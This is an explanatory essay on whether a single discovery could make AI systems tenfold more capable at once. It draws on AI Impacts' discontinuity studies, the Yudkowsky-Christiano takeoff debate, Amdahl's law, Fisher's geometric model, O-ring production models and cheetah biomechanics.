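# Can a single advance make an AI system ten times more capable at one stroke?

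## The question and how a jump is measured

AI systems improve because companies spend more on building them and researchers find better ways to build them. Most forecasters expect both to continue, but they disagree about how much a single new method could improve a system. Some think one discovery could make a system ten times more capable almost at once. Others answer that when thousands of engineers are already working to improve a system, many separate things limit it, so fixing any one of them brings only a modest gain.

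A single advance here means one identifiable idea, design or training method that arrives all at once. A bigger budget does not count, and neither does a long run of small improvements.

The answer affects how much warning people would get. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. If AGI comes through many smaller advances, governments and safety researchers can study weaker versions first. If it comes through one discovery, there may be no weaker version worth studying. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, raises the further danger that a single project could end up far ahead of everyone else.

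### Ten times what?

Capability has no natural unit, so nobody can check the claim that a system is "ten times more capable" until someone names a metric. The choice of metric can reverse the answer. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). They were not clearly an improvement in energy per dollar, though the cost evidence is weak. Even a simple machine can be measured in many ways. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight things that a new cotton gin might change, from the amount of cotton one worker cleans in a day to the number of injuries.

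For AI, three candidates matter most: computation saved, benchmark scores and economic output.

Computation needs some explaining. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, over and over, until its outputs improve. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and the total is the training computation, or "compute". For the leading models it has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, whose report language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. Algorithmic progress is a separate source of improvement: a better method reaches the same performance with less arithmetic. Forecasters multiply the two to get effective compute, which the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define as compute times the quality of the algorithms:

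$$E = C \times A$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations the developer runs, and $A$ is the efficiency of the method relative to some reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations, using a method that needs a tenth as many operations as 2020 methods did for the same result. Relative to 2020, $A$ is 10, so the effective compute is $10^{26}$ operations.

On this metric, "ten times" has an exact meaning, but it is a smaller gain than it sounds. At fourfold to sixfold growth a year, training computation rises tenfold in fifteen to twenty months without any new ideas. A discovery that cut the computation needed for training tenfold would bring progress forward by about that long, or somewhat less, because better algorithms were already adding to the trend.

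Ten times the effective compute does not give ten times the performance. Performance follows a power law, in which each doubling of an input yields a fixed fractional improvement. A more efficient system may also still be unable to do anything new. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the two kinds of gain. Greater efficiency lets AI do more research per unit of computation on tasks it can already do, while greater capability lets it take on a larger share of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research needs both, and neither can substitute for the other.

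Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions, and their scores stop at 100 percent, so a model that scores 44 percent cannot raise its score tenfold. Forecasters can count errors instead, but that can change which test shows more progress. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Sarma and colleagues report a rise from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024. Right answers roughly doubled, while wrong answers fell to a quarter. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, scores went from roughly 8 percent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Right answers more than quadrupled, but wrong answers fell by less than a third.

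Scores can also leap when ability has grown only a little. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right with probability $p$, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the score from 3 percent to 35 percent, more than ten times as high. The test has a threshold, a level of ability below which the score stays near zero and above which it climbs steeply. Sarma and colleagues cite 2023 work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which found that many apparent leaps turn into smooth curves when researchers score models by the probability they give to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

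That does not explain every leap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This leap came from a real change in method, but it involved only one skill, and the report contrasts it with overall performance, which improves steadily.

Economic output is the metric that people outside the field care about most. World output doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. At that pace a tenfold rise takes about 83 years, so a tenfold jump in output is a much larger claim than a tenfold jump in computation, which takes less than two years. Output also lags behind capability. Electricity took decades to show up in measured productivity, and an AI laboratory could make rapid gains internally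 before it sold anything.

### Counting in years of past progress

AI Impacts compares jumps across metrics as different as these by counting how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It calls a jump a discontinuity when a particular technological advance pushes a metric substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units are worth 100 years of progress. Five years have passed, so AI Impacts records a discontinuity of 95 years:

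$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{old value}}{\text{earlier rate per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

For exponential trends, the same formula uses the logarithm of the metric. The formula subtracts the elapsed time so that catching up to the trend does not count as a jump. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress in a day, the result is zero. The method needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. AI Impacts reports only jumps worth at least ten years of expected progress. It calls a jump large if it is worth at least a hundred years, and robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

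Chess programs are a modest example. In a long-running list of computer chess ratings, AI Impacts found a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. The group's later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump at four years and dates it to 2008. It reports no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The two figures presumably describe the same event, and the difference between them shows how much such estimates depend on judgement.

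The number of years by which an advance is ahead of its time can depend heavily on the curve used to describe earlier progress. AI Impacts reports that the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising.

An advance can therefore produce a tenfold gain without being a discontinuity, and vice versa. Training computation alone grows at least fourfold a year, so a discovery would have to multiply effective compute by about a million to put it ten years ahead of its trend. A tenfold discovery would not make AI Impacts' list. World output grows by only about a third in ten years, so an invention could far exceed that trend without coming close to a tenfold gain.

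AI Impacts excludes jumps in metrics that start from zero. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. Every new product makes such a jump, so counting these cases would not help estimate how often trends break.

The exclusion matters more than the scooter example suggests, because people who expect a sudden jump in AI often have in mind something entirely new, like the first aeroplane that could fly. AI Impacts replies that if a new thing matters, some older and broader metric should jump with it. For example, an AI with a revolutionary new trait would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit. The reply is reasonable, but it rests on a general expectation about technology, and AI Impacts says that a counterexample would weaken it.

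### A jump, a faster pace, a steep slope

Three different events all get the name "sudden progress".

One kind of jump is a jump in level, where the metric leaps and then returns to its old pace. Another is a lasting change of pace, where the leap itself may be small but the metric gains more each year than it did before. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set the airspeed record in 1956, it was 19 years ahead of the trend. The faster pace that followed was arguably more significant, as records had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year and then began rising by 129. Superconductors had both kinds of jump at once. A material discovered in 1987 brought the equivalent of 140 years of progress in maximum operating temperature, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

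Grace (2020), writing about the early Egyptian pyramids, thinks a discontinuity is often just the start of a change in the growth rate. If a new method makes ten years of rapid improvement possible, the total gain may well be tenfold, but many later advances will have contributed to it, so the new method can't take all the credit.

The third is growth that is smooth but very fast. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, expects about three years of growth, with no jump, between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI can make progress this fast without any single great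 discovery.

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to transforming it, and they often call a smooth takeoff "slow". The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that outsiders will think "slow" means far in the future, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Long-run averages cannot show whether progress came from many small gains or one big one, since both can produce the same growth rate. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) analysed about 1.74 million records of electronic components. Across the 29 capabilities they examined closely, 77.8 percent of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain supplied 79.3 percent of the improvement on average, though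 starting each window at an advance favours the first year. Their threshold for a substantial advance was a gain of about 1.26 times, so components do improve in steps, but those steps can be far smaller than tenfold.

AI progress may follow the same pattern. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models recent gains as the product of two technologies, the base language model and later training that teaches it to reason step by step. In that model, progress looks exponential only while new breakthroughs keep arriving.

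### The dispute since 2008

The argument took its familiar form in late 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, held that once researchers built human-like AI, extra computation and the AI's own abilities would carry it far beyond human level. He thought this could take anything from a few hours to a few years. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected AI to spread as farming and industry had, through many inventions over decades or longer. He wrote that even the best tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

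Their debate mixed two questions. Yudkowsky's argument relied heavily on the feedback loop, which can start without a tenfold discovery, while Hanson's remark about small insights is directly relevant to what one discovery can do.

Ten years later Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradual side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before powerful AGI exists, and in *Arguments about fast takeoff* he says the disagreement is mainly about that earlier period. He states his prediction in terms of how fast the economy doubles, so that it can be tested. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Also in 2018, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published the group's review of the arguments for a large jump near AGI. The review found none of them convincing enough to raise the odds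 above the very low rate of such jumps in technology generally, but it left the question open.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this directly on 14 September 2021, in a written exchange in the series *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. By then, Yudkowsky's thesis was more plainly about discovery. He compared transformative AI to a nuclear bomb, which one either has or does not have, and argued that the first such AI will come when somebody finds out how to make machines truly intelligent. Progress may look gradual in hindsight, he argued, but on a metric that nobody knew to track at the time. Christiano argued that whoever can build something impressive could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that somebody will have built it because AI companies are trying hard to make useful systems.

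In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a more specific version of the sudden view. He expects today's language models to fall short of AGI, and a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, to reach it. He thinks that once someone has that algorithm, AI could go quickly from unimpressive to far superhuman. AI Impacts' method is hard to apply to this case, because an algorithm that nobody has found has no earlier data points, and the trend in language models comes from a different algorithm.

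## Why many limiting factors make a tenfold gain unlikely, and when they do not

An undiscovered algorithm has no track record, so the case against a tenfold jump has to rest on a general argument about how systems improve. Engineers improve a system by finding what is holding it back and fixing it, starting with the easiest problems. After years of this work, the easy fixes are gone. Many limiting factors remain, and each caps performance while the other parts stay as they are, but no single one accounts for much of the shortfall.

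### Fixing the worst part first

Imagine a computing job whose four parts take 80, 10, 6 and 4 seconds, 100 in all. Eliminating the longest part would make the job five times as fast. Suppose instead that engineers can halve the time of any part with the same effort, and always choose the longest. After three rounds, the 80-second part takes 10 seconds and the whole job takes 30. Eliminating that part would now make the job only 1.5 times as fast. After two more rounds, the parts take 5, 5, 6 and 4 seconds, and eliminating the longest would make the job 1.43 times as fast.

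The engineers have made the job five times as fast, the same gain that one brilliant discovery would have brought at the start. Their work has left no single part of the job where another large gain is possible.

In real systems, some parts are harder to improve than others, so a large bottleneck can survive if it is hard enough to fix. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, wrote of the obstacles that slowed the machines of his day: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." His main example was housekeeping, the instructions that organise and move data rather than calculate with it. For about ten years, housekeeping had made up 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed. Amdahl thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve the amount of housekeeping, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size.

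Long optimisation therefore leaves either many modest bottlenecks or a large one that nobody has yet been able to remove. This is good evidence against an easy tenfold gain that everyone has overlooked, but weaker evidence against a discovery that solves a hard problem.

AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to computer hardware. If adding hardware were a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of AI performance, so it would be surprising if they had left that gain until the end.

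### Amdahl's law

Removing even a large bottleneck can bring less than one might expect. Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but computer scientists later turned its reasoning into a formula. Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern version, for an improvement that makes a fraction $f$ of a job run $k$ times as fast:

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

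The denominator is the new running time as a share of the old one. The untouched part still takes $1-f$, and the improved part takes $f/k$. If the improvement eliminates that part, $f/k$ falls to zero and the speedup is $1/(1-f)$.

Suppose that housekeeping took 40 percent of the running time as well as 40 percent of the instructions. Eliminating it would make the computer $1/0.6$, or 1.67, times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, the eliminated part must take at least 90 percent of the running time, so that no more than a tenth remains. If a part that takes 90 percent of the time is made ten times faster instead of eliminated, the overall speedup is only 5.3.

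The part of a system that an advance doesn't improve can limit the overall gain, even when that part is tiny. Hill and Marty consider a program in which 99 percent of the work can be split among many processors. On 1,024 basic processors it runs only 91 times as fast as on one, because the other 1 percent still takes as long as before.

When engineers remove one bottleneck, another usually limits the system. Amdahl estimated that housekeeping alone would limit parallel machines to five to seven times the speed of sequential ones. He also thought that irregularities in real physics problems, such as uneven boundaries and materials, would make parallel machines roughly three to ten times slower than on a simplified problem.

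Amdahl's law applies only to a job of fixed size, and people with faster machines often tackle bigger problems. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a note printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, points out that on these problems the sequential part can become negligible, and large numbers of processors then work very efficiently. Similarly, an AI method could bring a small gain on today's tasks and a much larger one on tasks that nobody yet attempts.

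### Factors that multiply

Amdahl's law suits systems in which the parts take turns and their times add up. In many other systems the parts work together, and the value of each depends on how good the others are. Better training data, for example, is worth more to a model that is large enough to learn from it. A simple formula for such systems multiplies the factors:

$$P = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \cdots \times x_n^{w_n}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n = 1$$

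Here $P$ is performance, each $x$ is the quality of one factor, and its weight $w$ measures how strongly performance depends on that factor. Because the weights add up to one, doubling every factor doubles performance.

With ten equally weighted factors, each weight is 0.1, so improving one factor tenfold multiplies performance by $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26. To raise performance tenfold through that factor alone, engineers would have to improve it ten-billion-fold. They could also improve all ten factors tenfold, since ten gains of 1.26 multiply to about ten.

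The ten equal weights are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If a factor had a weight of one half, improving it tenfold would produce a 3.2-fold gain. In the formula for effective compute, both factors have a weight of one, so a tenfold better algorithm raises effective compute tenfold, though it does not raise performance tenfold.

The calculation also assumes that an advance improves only one factor. A general-purpose method might improve several at once, and if it improved each of the ten factors tenfold, performance would rise tenfold too. The argument is therefore stronger against an improvement to one component than against a better way of building all of them.

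### Fisher's geometric model

Improving one part of a complicated system often makes another part worse. The biologist R. A. Fisher built a model of this problem in 1930 to explain why evolution might proceed by small steps. Tenaillon (2014) reviews the model and relevant experiments in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*.

Fisher described an organism by $n$ independent traits, each with a best value. The organism is a point in a space with one dimension per trait, and the ideal combination of traits is another point, at distance $d$. The closer the organism is to the ideal, the fitter it is. A mutation moves the organism a distance $r$ in a random direction, generally changing all the traits at once. The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the ideal.

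Let $\theta$ be the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction of the ideal. The square of the new distance is $d^2 - 2dr\cos\theta + r^2$, which is smaller than $d^2$ only when

$$\cos\theta > \frac{r}{2d}$$

A very small mutation helps if it points even slightly towards the ideal, while a larger one has to point more nearly straight at it. Extra traits make that harder to do by luck. In a space of many dimensions, almost every random direction is close to a right angle from the ideal, and $\cos\theta$ is typically only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With more than about ten traits, the chance that a mutation helps is approximately

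$$P_{\text{helps}} \approx \Pr(Z > x), \qquad x = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2d}$$

where $Z$ is a random number from the standard bell curve. For an organism with 100 traits at distance 1 from the ideal, $x$ is simply $5r$. A mutation of size 0.2 then helps about 16 percent of the time, and one of size 0.6 about 0.1 percent of the time. An organism with only two traits has much better odds:

| Size of change | Chance that it helps, 2 traits | Chance that it helps, 100 traits |
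|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.1% |

A change that brought the organism ten times closer to the ideal would have to point within six degrees of the ideal. With 100 traits, fewer than one in $10^{99}$ random directions are that close.

There may also be too little left to gain. In Tenaillon's standard version of the model, fitness is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the ideal, so an organism at distance 1 has 61 percent of the highest possible fitness. Even a perfect mutation would make it only 1.65 times as fit. A tenfold gain is possible only for an organism that starts at least 2.15 units from the ideal. Engineers rarely know the best performance a technology can reach, so they can't apply this limit as directly.

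Experiments with viruses and bacteria support this pattern. According to Tenaillon, up to 20 percent of mutations helped in strains of a bacterial virus with extremely low fitness, but researchers detected none that helped in strains with high fitness. In a long-running experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the mutations that took over each raised fitness by up to 10 percent.

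### Why evolution still takes some large steps

Fisher concluded that adaptation relies on very small mutations. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that even a useful mutation can die out by chance, because it begins in only one individual. The smaller its benefit, the more likely this is. Tiny improvements are common, but most of them vanish, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. If the chance of survival is proportional to size, the most productive size in the 100-trait example is about 0.15. Maxwell and Sober (2023), in *Gradualism, Natural Selection, and the Randomness of Mutation*, conclude that Kimura's result defeats Fisher's argument for gradual evolution.

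*The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 1999) examines the whole series of steps a population takes towards a fixed ideal. A large step can help early on, when the population is far from the ideal, but the same step would overshoot later, so successful steps become smaller on average. In Orr's simulations, their sizes follow a nearly exponential distribution, with many small steps and a few large ones. The largest step is on average far larger than Fisher's argument implied.

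Genetic evidence supports this more than it supports evolution by countless tiny changes. Orr cites insects from at least three orders that became resistant to the same class of insecticide through an identical change in one gene. As few as five regions of the genome account for the striking differences in form between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte. People influenced both cases, by spraying insecticide or breeding maize, and some biologists called such evidence misleading for that reason. Orr replies that natural adaptations also often involve a few genes of large effect.

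Steps that are large by this standard can still be far smaller than tenfold. In Tenaillon's approximation for when helpful mutations are very rare, the average successful mutation closes a fraction $4/n$ of the remaining gap in the logarithm of fitness, where $n$ is the number of traits. With 100 traits that is 4 percent, so closing nine-tenths of the gap takes about 56 successful mutations.

All of this assumes that the ideal stays fixed. Maxwell and Sober argue that if it shifts substantially as the population evolves, the case for ever smaller steps fails. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that more complex organisms take larger steps when the ideal moves, the reverse of what happens when it is fixed. Helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms, so the population waits longer for one and presumably falls further behind the ideal. Targets move in technology too,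 and a system that engineers tuned for an old purpose may have room for large gains on a new one.

### What engineers can do that mutations cannot

Fisher's mutations have random directions, whereas an engineer can choose the direction of a change. In the 100-trait example, a change of size 0.6 helps if it points within about 72 degrees of the ideal. Random changes almost never do, but an engineer with a roughly correct theory of the system could routinely make changes that do. To get ten times closer to the ideal, the engineer would still have to choose a direction accurate to within six degrees and get the size of the change right.

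Engineers can also change one part of a system while shielding the rest. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* studies a version of Fisher's model in which each mutation affects only one group of traits. Whether this makes large changes safer depends on where the system falls short of its ideal. If the shortfall is spread evenly over 100 traits, each group of ten is closer to its own ideal, which exactly cancels the benefit of having fewer traits to disturb. But if the whole shortfall lies in one group of ten, a change of size 0.6 confined to that group helps almost one time in five, versus one in a thousand if it affects all 100 traits.

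Natural selection keeps a mutation only if it survives in the organism as it is. Engineers can keep working on a promising prototype that performs worse than the old design, adjusting the other parts until it works. They can also copy a solution from a different field.

Fisher's model is therefore a poor guide to the largest improvement a designer could make, but it is better evidence about how much understanding a large improvement requires. AI researchers often know that a method works before they know why, so their work falls somewhere between blind mutation and deliberate design. The more the parts of their systems interact, the more a large change depends on knowledge they may not have.

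### Metrics that nobody optimised

The argument so far applies to systems that people or natural selection have already been improving on the relevant metric. Without that history, there is no reason to think the easy gains have already been made. A large gain may be an overhang, meaning that it was already achievable but hadn't been made because nothing was optimising for it.

Christiano made this distinction central to the debate in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He argued that evolution produces smooth change in whatever it selects for, but that other features can change extremely fast. Selection has long favoured speed in cheetahs, for example, but did not primarily favour science or technology in chimpanzees. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him as saying that we should not be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at such things.

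A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives a more familiar example. A student spends years on physics, picking up a good deal of mathematics along the way, and then needs abstract algebra for a research project. The student learns it unusually fast because studying physics has already built the underlying skills. Someone who had tracked only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, even though the student had been progressing steadily in physics.

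It is plausible that metrics people optimise change smoothly, while those they neglect may jump. Christiano expects AI companies to optimise for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly. Two objections weaken the principle.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that people can spend long periods looking in the wrong direction, during which an overhang builds up even on a metric they care about. It gives only a 30 percent chance that researchers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. A commenter replies that intelligence jumped because evolution was not selecting for it at all, whereas AI developers are. That answers the comparison with evolution but does not rule out an overhang, because developers can want a more useful system and still never try the idea that would produce one.

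*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that optimisation could make leaps more common, because anyone who improves a metric directly looks for the fastest way to raise it. This seems right early in a search. If a tenfold gain is easy to find, people who are looking for it should find it sooner than people who are not. As the search goes on, more of the remaining gains are ones that existing methods cannot find.

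### One factor that holds back the rest

If nine machines on a factory line can each process 1,000 parts an hour and the tenth only 100, the line makes 100 parts an hour. Replacing the slow machine with one as fast as the others raises output tenfold at once, while improving any other machine doesn't raise it at all.

An owner who cared about cost would not have built such a factory, with nine machines that have ten times the capacity they need. After long optimisation, all ten machines would handle about 100 parts an hour, and replacing any one of them would not increase output. A strict bottleneck therefore permits a tenfold jump only when the other parts have spare capacity for some separate reason. Perhaps they were cheap, or somebody built them for another purpose, or everyone expected to fix the slow part years ago and failed.

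Computers built for other work are an obvious candidate for spare capacity in AI, because there are so many of them. AI Impacts accepts that human-level AI software written today might spread quickly to a lot of existing hardware. But it argues that such copying can only enlarge a jump that has already happened. A new audio player can also run on millions of machines, but this changes little because those machines already have players that are only slightly worse. Spare hardware matters most when the new software is already far better than what it replaces.

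Economists have applied a similar idea to whole economies. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models production chains in which a problem at any point can reduce output substantially, and the model easily produces 50-fold differences in income between countries. Those differences also depend on other effects, including the way each industry's output feeds into others, so the result does not mean that fixing one weak link would make a poor country rich. In AI research, people disagree about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit what additional automated researchers could do.

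### A new kind of design

Fisher's model assumes a single ideal design, and *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* lists this assumption among the model's foundations. But many systems may have several good designs, with worse ones in between. In such a system, an engineer who accepts only small improvements will get stuck at the best version of the current design, even if a very different design would work much better.

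Tenaillon describes a model of this kind by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. It has $N$ genes, and the effect of each depends on $K$ others. When $K$ is zero, there is a single peak that small improvements can always reach. As $K$ rises, the landscape becomes more rugged, until it is essentially random. More interaction between the parts therefore makes the existing design harder to improve step by step, but also makes it more likely that a better one exists elsewhere.

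It is unclear how often real systems get stuck like this. Tenaillon notes that in most evolution experiments, populations converge on similar fitness, which does not fit a landscape with many peaks of different heights. But those experiments cover simple organisms in controlled conditions, and engineers work with a much wider range of designs.

A new design can escape the limits of an old one. No improvement to a sail will move a ship without wind, but a steam engine does not need wind. Yet new designs start out immature. Suppose a new design could eventually be 100 times as good as the old one, but its first version achieves only 2 percent of that potential. That version is twice as good as the old design, and the remaining fiftyfold gain comes from later improvements. The discovery then produces only a small jump, followed by faster progress. For an immediate tenfold jump, the first version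 would have to reach 10 percent of its potential before anyone had spent years refining it.

### When every part has to work

In the multiplicative formula with ten equal weights, each factor has little influence. Without the small weights, the same kind of interaction can produce a very large jump.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product. The theory takes its name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In the simplest version, every task either succeeds or makes the product worthless, and mistakes are independent. The chance that the whole process works is then the product of the reliabilities of its $n$ steps:

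$$Q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

If nine steps of a ten-step process work 95 percent of the time and the other works 10 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds $0.95^9 \times 0.1$, or 6.3 percent, of the time. Raising the weak step to 95 percent lifts the success rate to $0.95^{10}$, or 59.9 percent, a 9.5-fold gain. A metric that gave equal credit for each completed step would rise much less, from 86.5 percent to 95 percent.

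Interacting factors can therefore make a jump more likely or rule it out, depending on how unequal they are and how they combine. If all ten steps were already 95 percent reliable, perfecting one would raise the success rate by only about 5 percent. Because reliability cannot exceed 100 percent, improving a single step can produce a tenfold gain only if that step now works no more than a tenth of the time.

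The repair is useful only if the other steps are reliable enough. If they were each 50 percent reliable, fixing the weak one would still improve the success rate 9.5-fold, but only from 0.02 percent to 0.19 percent. Years of work on nine steps can produce almost no visible result until somebody fixes the tenth, so an observer who saw only the success rate would give the final repair all the credit.

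A moderate improvement to every step can also produce a large gain, even when no step is especially weak, as happens when a model adds ten-digit numbers. Kremer uses this effect to explain how small differences in workers' skill could contribute to enormous gaps in income between countries. Similarly, a general method that made an AI system a little more reliable at everything could greatly increase the number of long tasks it completes.

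However, optimisation makes the extreme case less likely. In Kremer's model, firms with skilled workers in every other task gain the most from a skilled worker in the last one, so they bid the most to hire one. Engineers have the same incentive to fix the one weak step in an otherwise excellent system. If that step stays at 10 percent for long, probably nobody knows how to fix it.

Repeated attempts can also reduce the jump. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a production chain, as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. In software, it can when results are easy to check. A process that succeeds 6.3 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 36 independent attempts. Users who can afford that many attempts already have a working system, so the repair mainly saves them money.

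Tasks also vary in what they require. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 percent doubles the expected length of the chain of people who pass it on, from ten to twenty. A reader of the essay replies that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills people can pass on may grow smoothly even if each one spreads abruptly. Similarly, fixing one weakness in an AI system would transform its performance only on tasks where that weakness was decisive.

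People can also do the steps that a machine does poorly. AI Impacts considers the argument that a machine must reach a minimum standard on every skill before it can replace a human worker, by which time it would be far better than the human at some of them. It replies that new technology can usually work alongside people, though with some inefficiency. If a person performs the weak step with 95 percent reliability, the ten-step process already succeeds 59.9 percent of the time. Automating that step then saves the person's time and wages without raising the success rate, so the size of the jump depends on how much slower and more expensive the process was with a person in it.

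## Predators: what long selection left to gain

Predators are a good test of this argument because natural selection has been improving them for a very long time. To make a kill, a cheetah has to find an antelope, creep close unnoticed, accelerate, follow the antelope's turns and bring it down, all without overheating or breaking a leg. Selection has also been making antelopes harder to catch. A mutation that improved one of the cheetah's abilities would leave the others as they were, so it is hard to see how any single mutation could make a cheetah ten times as good at hunting.

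Hunting success, the most obvious metric, may not even leave room for a tenfold gain. *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala* (Wilson, Hubel and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier fieldwork in which African wild dogs caught their prey in 15.5 percent of hunts. A dog that never failed would be only 6.5 times as successful. Speed has no such ceiling, so it is a better test.

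### Doubling a cheetah's top speed

Suppose a mutation doubled a cheetah's top speed and changed nothing else. The highest speed Wilson and colleagues recorded for a cheetah was 23.8 metres per second, about 86 kilometres per hour. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at twice the speed the cheetah's muscles would have to supply four times as much energy in each sprint. If they were no more efficient, they would also produce about four times as much heat.

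Turning would be harder still. An animal running at speed $v$ around a curve of radius $r$ needs a sideways acceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{r}$$

so at twice the speed it needs four times the sideways force to make the same turn. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a sideways acceleration of 13 metres per second squared makes an animal effectively 66 percent heavier, because its legs have to push against the turn as well as hold up the body. Using that value as an example:

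| | At 23.8 m/s | At 47.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy per kilogram | 283 joules | 1,133 joules |
| Radius of a turn at 13 m/s² sideways | 44 metres | 174 metres |
| Load on the legs in a 44-metre turn, relative to standing | 1.7 times | 5.4 times |

The faster cheetah would have to run in a circle four times as wide or carry more than five times its weight on its legs. Its paws would probably slip before its legs bore that load. None of the four species in the study reached its greatest forward and sideways accelerations in the same stride, which suggests that grip already limits them. To use its new speed in a chase, the cheetah would also need stronger bones and better grip, which one mutation is unlikely to supply.

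A cheetah also rarely needs its top speed. Only about 2 percent of the strides that Wilson and colleagues analysed were faster than 19.9 metres per second, or 84 percent of the maximum. *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* used data loggers on wild cheetahs and found that they sprint to close the distance, then slow down five to eight seconds before the hunt ends to follow the prey's turns. Doubling the top speed would shorten the sprint but do little for the part of the chase that follows. It would still help somewhat, since a faster cheetah could start its chase from further away and stalk less carefully.

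More powerful muscles would run into a different limit. Williams, Tan and colleagues (2009), in *Pitch then power*, studied polo ponies and racing greyhounds, which people have bred and trained for acceleration. At low speed, the animals' acceleration seems to be limited by the risk of tipping nose-up, as a motorcycle does when its rider opens the throttle too far. Muscle power seems to limit it only at higher speeds. Extra power would therefore help in the middle of a sprint but not at the start, unless the animal's shape changed too.

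### How far ahead of their prey predators are

Wilson and colleagues measured the results of the arms race. They put collars with GPS and motion sensors on five cheetahs, seven impalas, nine lions and seven zebras in northern Botswana, and recorded more than 5,500 runs. They also took small muscle samples from the hind legs and measured the power of single fibres in a laboratory. To avoid relying on outliers, they compared the species at the level of performance that only 2 percent of strides exceeded.

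| Predator's advantage | Cheetah over impala | Lion over zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Power of muscle fibres | 19% | 20% |
| Highest recorded speed | 34% | 49% |
| Acceleration | 50% | 24% |
| Deceleration | 73% | 70% |
| Turning | 15% | 10% |

The muscle result for cheetahs and impalas could be due to chance, because the samples came from few animals. The overall pattern is clearer. The predators are better at everything in the table, but always by less than a factor of two.

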